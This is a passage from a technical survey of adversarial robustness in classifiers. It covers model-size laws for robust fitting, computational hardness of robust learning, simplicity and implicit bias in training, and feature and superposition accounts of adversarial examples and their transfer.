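The Lipschitz constant L describes the score f, but a classifier's predictions depend only on the sign of f. Dividing f by 1,000 also divides L by 1,000 but doesn't move the decision boundary. The law avoids this problem by requiring the scores to fit labels of a fixed size, but its conclusion is still about the score. Von Berg and colleagues replaced L with class stability, S, which is the average distance from a random input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. S depends only on the decision boundary.

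Their law covers a finite class of classifiers under concentrated inputs and some mild conditions. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which must be at least n. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class has an ordinary error of at least ε, for example because of wrong labels. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least ε below that best error has a class stability of at most order

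(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

when d is large. For data of MNIST's size and p = 60,000, the square root is 0.036, and at a million it is 0.15. Keeping the boundary at a constant average distance takes p of order nd, as in the original law.

If the average distance is small, most inputs are susceptible. For example, if S is 0.05, at most half of all inputs can be 0.1 or more from a change in the predicted label, so the boundary susceptibility at r = 0.1 is at least one half. This bound applies to random new inputs, but it concerns changes in the predicted label, not whether the labels are correct.

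Neural networks with continuous weights form an infinite class. For these networks, von Berg and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds S, so an upper bound on it does not bound S, and the boundary may be farther away than the ratio suggests. In practice, computers store weights with finite precision. A network with p eight-bit weights belongs to a finite class whose size has a natural logarithm of about 5.5p, so the finite version can apply.

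The same mathematics helps explain why networks with more parameters than examples need not overfit. If every classifier in a class has a boundary that is far from the data on average, the class cannot match random labels well until p approaches nd. Below that size, low training error is good evidence of low error on new inputs, even when p is much larger than n.

### Large enough is not the same as smooth

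Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. Bombari and colleagues (2023), cited by both Peter and von Berg and colleagues, studied random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. The sums of random waves that Belkin and colleagues enlarged past the interpolation peak are also random-feature models. In the setting Bombari and colleagues studied, these models remained sensitive to small changes in the input however many parameters they had. Another simplified model of a network, the neural tangent kernel, did become robust at about nd parameters for some activations. It is an open question whether ordinary training of classifiers behaves like the second model, although von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks kept their boundaries farther from the data.

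Parameters are also harder to count when engineers prune a network (delete most of its weights after training), because the choice of which weights to keep can store information about the labels. Kumar, Luo and Sellke's 2024 version of the law for sparse networks, which Peter summarises, therefore adds this information to the parameter count.

A defender can avoid the requirement by not fitting the noise. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, a function that outputs 0.8 or −0.8 according to the correct class has a training error of about 0.36, equal to the noise level. It classifies every input the same way the ideal rule does, and the law sets no minimum for its size or steepness. It may need few parameters if the ideal boundary is simple.

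Fitting wrong labels smoothly can be harmful. If f equals −1 at an example whose correct label is +1, it stays negative everywhere within 1/L of that example. With L = 2, every wrong label produces a ball of wrong predictions with a radius of at least 0.5, and an attacker only has to push an input to the edge of one. A steeper function could limit the same mistake to a smaller ball.

A smooth fit does not guarantee useful predictions on new inputs, and robust error on those inputs depends on more than the model's size. The network with one neuron per training example fits every label with L at most 10, but a new random point on the sphere almost always falls outside all of its caps, where the network outputs 0 and favours neither class.

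## How large must a model be to stay robust on new data?

A network can be robust at every training example and still fail on most new inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about nd parameters are enough for robustness on n training examples of dimension d, but robustness on new inputs can require a number that grows exponentially with d. The second result concerns expressive power alone. If no setting of the network's parameters gives a low robust error, neither more data nor a better training method will help.

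They assume that any two inputs with different labels are at least 2s apart and that the attack radius r is smaller than s. Without these assumptions, there may be no robust classifier of any size.

### Robust on the training examples

Li and colleagues build a robust network from one small part for each class 1 training example. Each part approximates the distance from the input to its example, which takes about d parameters, and then turns this distance into a bump that is above 3/4 within r of the example and below 1/(2n) a little farther out. The network adds up the bumps, multiplies the sum by 4 and subtracts 5/2.

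Within r of an example of class 1, the score is at least 4 × 3/4 − 5/2 = 1/2. Within r of an example of class 0, the bumps add up to less than 1/2, so the score is below −1/2. The network is therefore robust on all n examples. It has nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 154 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The theorem requires r to be less than half of s.

The known minimum was much lower, about √(nd), or 12,400 parameters for CIFAR-10. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, showed that the number of parameters needed depends on the ratio ρ = r/s. Fitting n labels without robustness takes about √n parameters, plus d to read the input. If ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), robustness increases this count only by logarithmic factors. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, however, that limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, far too small to cover any attack that matters.

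Larger ratios require more neurons. Kim and colleagues prove that when n is larger than d, some datasets require at least ρ²d neurons in the first layer. One such dataset has one example of class 0 at the origin and d examples of class 1 at distance 1 from it, each along its own axis, so s = 1/2. A first layer with m neurons responds to movement in at most m directions and ignores the rest. Measured only in those directions, the squared distance from the origin to the d examples is at most m/d on average, so at least one example is within √(m/d) of the origin in those directions.

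The attacker can move that example and the origin towards each other by ρ/2 each. If √(m/d) is less than ρ, the network then gives both inputs the same output, so it mislabels one of them. So m must be at least ρ²d. With d = 3,072 and ρ = 1/2, that is 768 neurons, with 2.4 million weights in total.

### Accurate everywhere, robust only near old examples

Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that an adversarially trained network can be accurate on new images but much less robust on them than on its training images. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show how few parameters a network needs to behave this way. They start with an ordinary network that is accurate but not robust, then replace its output within distance r of each training example with that example's label.

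The overrides take about nd extra parameters and bring the robust training error to zero. They don't reduce ordinary accuracy, because no input of the other class lies close enough to a training example for an override to change its label. But most new inputs are far from every training example, and the network is still vulnerable to attack on those inputs. If a robust classifier would have to be exponentially large, a network of moderate size can do well on the adversarial training objective only through something like these overrides. This argument shows that a network with such overrides exists, but it doesn't show that training finds one.

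### A robust rule that always exists

Let A be the set of all possible inputs of class 1 and B the set of all possible inputs of class 0. As long as the two are separated, the rule that Yang and colleagues relied on, which picks the nearer class, is robust at every attack radius below s. It predicts class 1 where this function is positive:

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)).

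This function is 1 on A, −1 on B and 0 at points equally far from both. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/s.

The formula is short, but computing it requires knowing the whole shape of A and B. A network can approximate f by dividing the unit cube into cells so small that f hardly changes within each one, and storing a value for each cell. Li and colleagues prove that about (1/(s − r))^d parameters are enough, up to smaller factors. With s − r = 0.1, this comes to about 100 parameters in two dimensions, but 10^784 for MNIST-sized images, which have 784 pixels.

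Even without an attacker, separated classes can require an exponentially large network, for example when the inputs form a grid with spacing 2s and their labels follow no pattern. Networks of moderate size classify natural photographs accurately, so photographs must have more structure than separation alone. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether robustness is still hard when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, which makes ordinary classification as easy as it can be.

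### Why a flat boundary is not enough

A 10 × 10 grid of points lies on a horizontal plane in three dimensions, with neighbours 0.1 apart. A coin toss for each point determines its class. If the coin lands heads, the point moves up by 0.01 and joins class 1, and if it lands tails, the point moves down by 0.01 and joins class 0. The original plane then separates the classes without error, and a learner can find a nearly perfect flat boundary from a modest number of examples.

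An attacker with r = 0.01 can move every input back onto the plane, where height no longer distinguishes the classes. A robust rule has to use the input's horizontal position to find the nearest grid point, then classify the input by the coin toss at that point. Such a rule exists because the grid points are ten times as far apart as the attacker can move an input. Its boundary passes below every raised point and above every lowered one, so it is as complicated as the record of the coin tosses.

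We can use VC dimension to turn this into a minimum network size. If some network with at most p parameters is perfectly robust for every outcome of the tosses, then these networks can label the 100 points on the plane in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least 100. With K points along each axis in d dimensions, there are K^(d−1) such points.

The networks for different outcomes may have different layouts, but they all fit inside one larger network with p − 1 layers of p neurons, if some of its weights are set to zero. This larger network has at most about p³ parameters. The VC dimension v of a ReLU network is at most of order the square of its number of parameters, here p⁶. So p⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1), which means that p is at least of order

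K^((d−1)/6).

With K = 10 and ignoring constants, this is about 1,500 parameters for d = 20, but more than 10^130 for d = 784.

The argument must also cover networks that make some errors. If each network may mislabel up to 10 of the 100 points, one labelling is acceptable for every outcome that differs from it in at most 10 places, which is about 1.9 × 10¹³ outcomes. There are 2^100 outcomes, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the networks must still produce at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ different labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class with v = 12 produces at most 1.8 × 10¹⁶ labellings of 100 points, so v must be at least 13.

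Li and colleagues use a somewhat different count and find that v must be at least a twentieth of the number of grid points, which leaves the exponent unchanged. A smaller network therefore has a robust error above 10% for some outcome if all inputs are equally likely. The bound holds however small the attack radius is, because the points can be raised and lowered by less than that radius. It also applies to other kinds of model whose VC dimension grows no faster than a power of their number of parameters.

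### Data with few underlying dimensions

Images may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Li and colleagues cite work that compresses MNIST digits to about 10 numbers each. For data with d input dimensions that lie on a suitable k-dimensional surface, they prove that the number of parameters a robust network needs is at most exponential in k log d, rather than in d.

This guarantee covers only adversarial examples that lie on the surface. It doesn't cover the ones Richardson and Weiss found for their artificial faces and digits, which were all off the surface.

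Li and colleagues also prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable for some pairs of classes. Their lower bound is of order

( √(k/d) / (2s) )^(k/2).

Ignoring constants, this exceeds 1 only if k is larger than (2s)²d. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm. If 2s is 0.212, the bound is trivial unless k is at least 139. The true classes may be closer together than the sampled images, which would make the bound stronger.

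### When the accurate rule is simple and the robust one is not

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* had earlier constructed tasks with the same contrast. In one, every measurement is +1 or −1 and matches the class 51% of the time, much as in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model. Consider linear rules that add up some of the measurements and predict from the sign of the total. At r = 0.5 their errors are:

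| Measurements used | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 87% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | practically 100% |

Among these linear rules, the more accurate ones are less robust. Yet rounding all 10,001 measurements first, as in the Bernoulli model, keeps the error at 2.3% under attack. The conflict between accuracy and robustness here therefore comes from using only linear rules. But in Tsipras and colleagues' example of strong and weak clues, no rule, linear or not, could be both accurate and robust.

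Rounding is a small addition, but robustness on the paper's other task requires a far more complex classifier. Each input contains 100 random bits and one extra number. A fixed function g of the bits determines the label, and the extra number is 0.1 for label 1 and 0 for label 0. A rule that reads only the extra number is always right on unperturbed inputs. An attacker with r = 0.1 can set that number to 0.05 in every input, so a robust rule must compute g from the bits.

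If g was chosen at random, a small network almost certainly cannot compute it. Networks of a given design with p 32-bit parameters can compute at most 2^(32p) different functions. There are 2^(2^100) functions of 100 bits, so almost all of them need about 4 × 10²⁸ parameters or more. The paper states the result in terms of running time: any classifier that takes less than exponential time does hardly better than guessing under attack. In a more elaborate version, the clue is spread over many identically distributed coordinates so that none stands out, and the simple rule also withstands random noise.

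The paper acknowledges that random functions are unlikely to determine the labels of anything in nature. It suggests a milder version in which g is too hard only for the networks currently in use.

### Are photographs this hard?

All these lower bounds are worst cases. They show that some tasks with separated classes require enormous networks, but the proofs use tasks whose labels have no pattern. If the coins in the grid example had all come up heads on the left half and tails on the right, a single vertical plane would be robust. The size of a robust network depends on how irregular the pattern of labels is, which nobody has measured for photographs.

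With K = 4, which matches the measured separation of CIFAR-10, the lower bound is about 10^308 parameters. Even for worst-case data, the proof only rules out robust errors below about 10% for smaller networks, so the network with 71% robust accuracy that Frank cites does not refute the bound. But people recognise photographs despite small changes, with brains far smaller than any of these bounds would require. This is good evidence that some robust rule of manageable size exists for photographs, at least for changes that people do not notice.

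Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust accuracy on new images because of their limited expressive power, not the training methods. Their theorems show that this is possible, but not that it is likely. Yang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the training methods, and Richardson and Weiss's experiments with artificial images support this view.

### From smooth fitting to robust error on new data

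According to the law of robustness, a smooth fit to noisy labels takes about nd parameters. This law also concerns only the training examples, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust error on new data. *Does Order Matter*, from February 2026, derives a connection between the two for squared error.

Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has a mean squared error on the training examples that is ε below the noise level σ². An attacker can change each prediction by at most Lr, so the robust training error is at most σ² − ε + 2σLr + L²r². The robust test error is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise in new labels. The difference between the two is therefore at least

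ε − 2σLr − L²r².

If 10% of labels are wrong, for example, σ² is 0.36. A function that fits every training label with L = 2 has a robust training error of at most 0.04 at r = 0.1, but its robust test error is at least 0.36. A smoother fit would lower the upper bound on training error but not the lower bound on test error.

The paper also shows that, for functions with Lipschitz constant L, the difference is at most of order L·n^(−1/d), plus a small term for chance. This upper bound and the lower bound can both hold only if L is large enough. Without an attack, L has to grow at least like n^(1/d), as Wu, Huang and Zhang had found. With a fixed attack radius r, the required L stops growing once it reaches order 1/r. These formulas do not include the number of parameters, p, so they set no minimum size for a robust model.

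The paper's experiments trained convolutional networks with 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 MNIST images, in 100 combinations. The networks' outputs were mapped to between −1 and 1, and L was estimated as the steepest slope between any two training images. This estimate grew roughly like n^0.16 · p^0.03, where n is the number of training images and p the number of parameters. The law of robustness has exponents of 0.5 for n and −0.5 for p. The n^(1/d) bound, which doesn't include p, has an exponent of 0.1 for n if digits have about ten underlying dimensions. The paper concludes that the n^(1/d) bound describes MNIST better.

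This evidence is weak. The fitted formula explains only 31% of the variation, and the networks minimised a different loss from the one in the theory. The estimate of L also leaves out slopes close to each image, which an attacker uses. If a network's outputs are near 1 for the right class and −1 for the others, the steepest slope between training images is about 2 divided by the smallest distance between images of different classes. That number depends on the images and not on the network, so it would rise slowly with n and stay the same as p changes, even if the law of robustness were exactly right. The law also gives only a minimum for L and applies to noisy labels, while MNIST's are mostly correct.

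### No extra data, but a larger class

The 2026 sample bounds, under which robustness requires no extra data in the worst case, are consistent with the exponential bounds on size. The sample bounds compare the learner with the most robust classifier in its class, and a class of moderate size may not contain a good one.

In the grid task, flat boundaries have v = d + 1, so a learner needs relatively few examples to do nearly as well under attack as the best flat boundary. But in many dimensions, even the best one matches only about half of the coin tosses. A class that contains a robust rule for every outcome of the tosses has v of at least K^(d−1), and the sample bound grows in proportion to v.

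Every learner needs this much data, because the toss at one grid point gives no information about the others. With K = 10 and d = 20 there are 10¹⁹ grid points. A learner that has seen a million of them must guess at nearly all the rest once the attacker has hidden their height. A network of about nd parameters could store everything the learner has seen, so the limit in this task is the amount of data, and a larger network would not help.

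In the task with 100 random bits, the need for a large model can be separated from the need for training data. If the defender already knows g, the class can contain only the rule that computes g. This class has v = 0, so it needs no training data, but the rule is still enormous.

The method behind the sample bounds outputs a vote among classifiers, thousands of them for some classes, so the model it returns may also be larger than any in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest viewing the vote as a form of overparameterisation that enlarges the model by combining many classifiers instead of widening one. They stress that this is an analogy and that they have not proved the two equivalent.

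## Why does training miss a robust boundary that exists?

In Richardson and Weiss's experiments with artificial faces, a robust and accurate boundary existed, but training did not find it, even with wider networks or a million training images. One possible reason for such failures is that finding a robust rule takes too much computation. Another is that ordinary training tends to produce other rules that fit the data equally well.

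### Few examples, too many candidates

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were open to attack. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm.

One argument against the data explanation is a short proof. It assumes that one of N known candidate rules has no robust error. A candidate with a robust error above 1% makes no robust errors on n random examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that any such candidate does so is at most N × 0.99ⁿ. With N = 2^3,072, about 212,000 examples bring this chance below one third. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

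The learner has to check every candidate, and there are 2^3,072 of them, or about 10^925. A faster method may exist for some tasks, but Bubeck and his co-authors constructed a task that no algorithm in a large family can solve quickly.

### An easy clue on top of a hidden pattern

The family consists of statistical-query algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced. These algorithms learn from the answers to queries rather than from individual examples. Each query is a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and the answer is the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of up to τ. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries. Most learning methods fit this description, though the nearest-neighbour rule does not. Gradient-based training of neural networks fits because each step uses an average over many examples.

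The construction starts with two distributions on a line that have similar statistics but take different values. For example, class 0 could take the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and class 1 the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −1.73 and 1.73 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like a standard normal distribution, yet values from different classes are at least 0.73 apart. The actual construction uses more values, so that more of these averages match, and blurs each value slightly.

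Bubeck and his co-authors hide this pattern in k secret directions of a d-dimensional space and fill all other directions with normal noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can tell which class an input belongs to. With k = 100, inputs from different classes in the example are at least 7.3 apart, so the rule is also robust. But in a direction nearly perpendicular to the secret ones, both classes have an almost perfectly normal distribution, and there are exponentially many places to hide the pattern. Bubeck and his co-authors prove that every statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of d, even if the answers are extremely precise.

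The last step of the construction adds a coordinate that is 0 in class 0 and a small number ρ in class 1, so a linear rule can separate the classes. An attacker with a perturbation radius above ρ can erase this difference, leaving the learner with only the hidden pattern. Ordinary learning is therefore easy, but robust learning is infeasible for these algorithms, even though about d examples contain enough information to find the robust rule.

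The earlier task with 100 random bits also had one easy, fragile clue, but its robust rule was too large to compute. Here the robust rule is simple but hard to find. The proof covers fairly small attacks, since the robust rule withstands changes whose size grows more slowly than √(log d), while the inputs have a length of about √d.

### A secret key instead of secret directions

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed this limit. In its task, class 0 consists of random bit strings and class 1 consists of the output of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two secret primes, and records whether each root is odd or even. Someone who knows the primes can recognise the output. An efficient way to recognise it without the primes would refute the quadratic residuosity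 assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain other numbers.

An extra coordinate again reveals the label to an ordinary learner. The generator can produce only a tiny share of all strings, so a random string almost certainly differs from every generator output in many places. A robust rule therefore exists even against attacks comparable in size to the inputs.

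Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the known method for using the primes is efficient only if the attacker changes a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. They removed this limit with error-correcting codes, which let a reader recover a message after some of its bits have changed. Their version also needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient robust rule then tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can do better than chance under attack. In another of their tasks, based on the difficulty of solving linear equations with random errors, a learner can generate new examples of both classes and still cannot learn a robust rule.

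No one has proved any of these assumptions, because a proof would also settle the open question of whether P differs from NP. The weakest and therefore safest assumption is that one-way functions exist, since each of the others implies it. A quantum computer large enough to factor N would break the Blum–Blum–Shub task. The statistical-query theorem needs no such assumption, but it leaves open whether another kind of algorithm could succeed.

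### Do natural tasks hide such patterns?

All these tasks contain a pattern that someone hid on purpose. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse, that any task with an efficient robust rule that is infeasible to learn, in their sense, can be used to build a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if a task like classifying photographs could be used to build cryptography. Their optimistic interpretation is that efficient algorithms for robust learning exist for natural tasks, but researchers have not found them yet.

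However, their definition of "infeasible" requires a single efficient attacker to reduce every efficient learner to chance. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, since the network Frank cites has 71% robust accuracy on its ten classes. The converse therefore does not rule out a milder difficulty, in which moderate robustness is feasible but raising robust accuracy from 71% to 95% takes too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call a hardness proof for natural distributions the most important open question for their explanation.

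### Training that uses only the simplest clue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks where training ignores a robust rule that is easy to learn by itself. In one dataset, each input has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to determine the class. The first coordinate is positive in one class and negative in the other, so one threshold separates the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds.

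Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates trained networks used by shuffling the values of some coordinates across inputs. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect on accuracy and left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. When they removed the first coordinate before training, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the others and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks had enough data and expressive power to learn them too.

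An attacker would have to change many coordinates to fool a rule that averaged a separate prediction from each one, and the distance to that rule's boundary would grow like √d. The trained networks instead depended on one coordinate, which accounted for 99.6% of the most damaging single perturbation.

The same thing happened with images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, used the digits and ignored the vehicles, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. Small networks even relied on a simple clue that was right only 95% of the time instead of more complex clues that were always right, so their test accuracy was only about 95%.

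This is a problem for the 2016 advice, because training still returns the straight boundary even when a richer class contains a crooked one that would be both accurate and robust. Neither combining the votes of several networks nor adversarial training solved the problem. The datasets are artificial, with clues that are independent and clearly ranked by complexity, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that real images behave similarly.

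### Small weights and fragile networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, traced a similar failure to the size of the weights. They studied two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. By earlier theorems, once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training with a common loss steers it towards a particular goal. This is to make the sum of the squared weights as small as possible while every example keeps a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Training may stop at a point that only satisfies the first-order conditions for this goal.)

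For a linear classifier, this goal also puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples. For a network it can do the opposite. Take 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, each at distance 100 from the origin along its own axis, with half of them in each class. Both of the following networks have one neuron per example, which counts as +1 or −1 according to the example's class:

| Neuron for coordinate xⱼ | Score at each example | Change that flips the prediction |
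|---|---|---|
| ReLU(xⱼ/50 − 1) | +1 or −1, correct | at least 50 |
| ReLU(xⱼ/100) | +1 or −1, correct | less than 2.9 |

In the first network, a neuron outputs zero until its coordinate passes 50, so a small change to the input affects only one neuron. In the second, every neuron responds to any increase in its coordinate. An attacker can change the second network's score from 1 to −1 by raising each of the opposite class's 5,000 coordinates by 0.04, a Euclidean distance of only 2.83. But the second network has smaller weights and no offsets, so it is better by the training criterion.

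Vardi and his co-authors prove that training misses a robust boundary at every network width if the training examples are nearly perpendicular and few enough compared with d. For inputs of length √d, a change of order √(d/n) flips the trained network's prediction on every training example, although a network exists that withstands changes of order √d. In their experiments, the effect persisted with far more examples than the theorem allows. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped at least 92% of the training set, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

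*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to new inputs. Its data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. Up to logarithmic factors, k training examples are enough for gradient flow to reach a very low ordinary error at any network width. Yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the trained network's label for almost every new input, while a network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of size √d/8. For tight enough clusters, even the nearest-neighbour rule is robust.

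The theorem describes how the gap grows, not how large it is in practice. With d = 10,000, perpendicular centres and clusters of radius about 1, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters. With 26 clusters, √(d/k) is about 20 before constants, more than the 12.5 guaranteed for the robust network. Still, both results show that training can produce a fragile network at any size.

### Boundaries that tilt

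Natural data usually vary far more in some directions than in others. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that adversarial examples appear when the boundary lies close to the surface that contains the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) describes such a boundary as tilting along directions in which the data barely vary.

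Suppose that x₁ has a mean of +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that x₂ is noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. The rule that uses the sign of x₁ has a vertical boundary and misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. A typical class 1 input, at (1, 0), is at distance 1 from that boundary.

Suppose the training data include an unusual class 1 example at (−0.1, 0.01), which this rule misclassifies. The sign of x₁ + 20x₂ classifies it correctly, and the ordinary error rises only to 2.5%. But the boundary is now almost horizontal, and the typical input is only 0.05 from it. A test set would hardly reveal the change, because natural inputs almost never vary enough in x₂ to cross the boundary.

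Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers overfit in this way when training restricts the weights only slightly. When the restriction is strong, the classifier approaches the rule that picks the class whose average is nearer to the input, and adversarial examples are weakest. Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt.

### Useful features that people do not see

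In that example, x₂ contained no information about the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks often rely on small patterns that do contain such information. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps the classifier on natural inputs, but an attacker can change those inputs so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

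Suppose that x₂ has a mean of +0.01 in class 1 and −0.01 in class 0, still with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its sign now predicts the class 97.7% of the time, as often as the sign of x₁ does. The best rule uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ and is right on 99.8% of inputs. Ordinary training favors this rule because it is more accurate, although it leaves a typical input only 0.02 from the boundary. The fragility here comes from a feature that improves accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues attributed fragility to unnecessary features.

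Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training networks on images whose labels look wrong. They took each training image, chose a target class, and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted the target. They then labelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog with faint noise now had the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels:

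| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because all images of the same kind of object carry the same wrong label. If all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would label real dogs "cat" too. The new networks could only have learned the right answers from the faint changes.

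The two-dimensional example shows how this experiment can distinguish an informative feature from noise. Suppose we lower x₂ by 0.03 in every class 1 input, raise it by 0.03 in every class 0 input, and swap the labels. A learner that then relies on the sign of x₂ classifies 97.7% of natural inputs correctly if x₂ originally contained information, but only half of them if x₂ was noise. The accuracies in the table are therefore evidence against the view that adversarial examples come only from the boundary tilting along meaningless directions.

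In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features instead. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered images the labels of the originals and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It had good accuracy on ordinary images and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore affect which boundary ordinary training finds.

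### Objections to the feature explanation

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and found that a new network cannot learn to classify from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network, such as the tilt towards noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples.

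Gabriel Goh also found that, with randomly chosen targets, the changes leak a little information through robust features, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This leakage cannot explain the accuracy in the last row of the table, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the definition of a useful, fragile feature is too broad, since it can include the sum of a robust, useful feature and meaningless noise. The tilted score x₁ + 20x₂ is such a sum. Ilyas and colleagues agree about the definition but reply that networks trained on the relabelled images would not have generalised if all the features were of this kind.

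Ilyas and colleagues' results also do not show that accuracy requires fragile features. They describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists, but training with any standard loss produces an accurate but fragile one.

### Why one attack fools many networks

An attacker often does not have the target network, but can train another one on similar data and attack that. Perturbations that work on the second network frequently work on the target too. If both networks learn the same fragile features from the data, a change that reverses those features in one will reverse them in the other.

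Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each on the relabelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on the original test set. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of each design. The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often.

The theorems about gradient flow offer a similar explanation that doesn't require fragile features in the data. In Vardi and colleagues' proof, the harmful direction is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Frei and colleagues use the same kind of sum over the cluster centres. Neither sum depends on the network's width or starting weights, so one perturbation works against every network that gradient flow can reach. In these tasks, perturbations transfer between networks because the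 networks share a training method and data, even though robust networks exist.

### More features than dimensions

Two recent papers investigate how networks store features as a possible cause. A layer with m neurons has only m perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For instance, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but raising one by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. This interference stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that the interference adds up. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

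In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active, such a network packs more of them into the same neurons, which increases superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

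For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because no known method changes superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a few features from a long list. The autoencoders approximated the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary networks, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it. In the last stage of an ordinary network, a strong attack increased the number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause, but they cannot say how much it contributes.

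Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where they could calculate the true class after any change to the input. Each input lists evidence for k classes, the correct class has the most evidence, and the network must pass all the evidence through m numbers. When m was smaller than k, the attacks they found closely matched a formula based on the angles between the class directions. When m equaled k, the network could keep those directions perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

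The same formula explains the transfer of attacks between networks, because rotating all the class directions together leaves the formula unchanged. When evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence followed a strong common pattern, the networks ended up with almost the same arrangement up to rotation, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the feature itself, but on this account the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on which other features it overlaps with.

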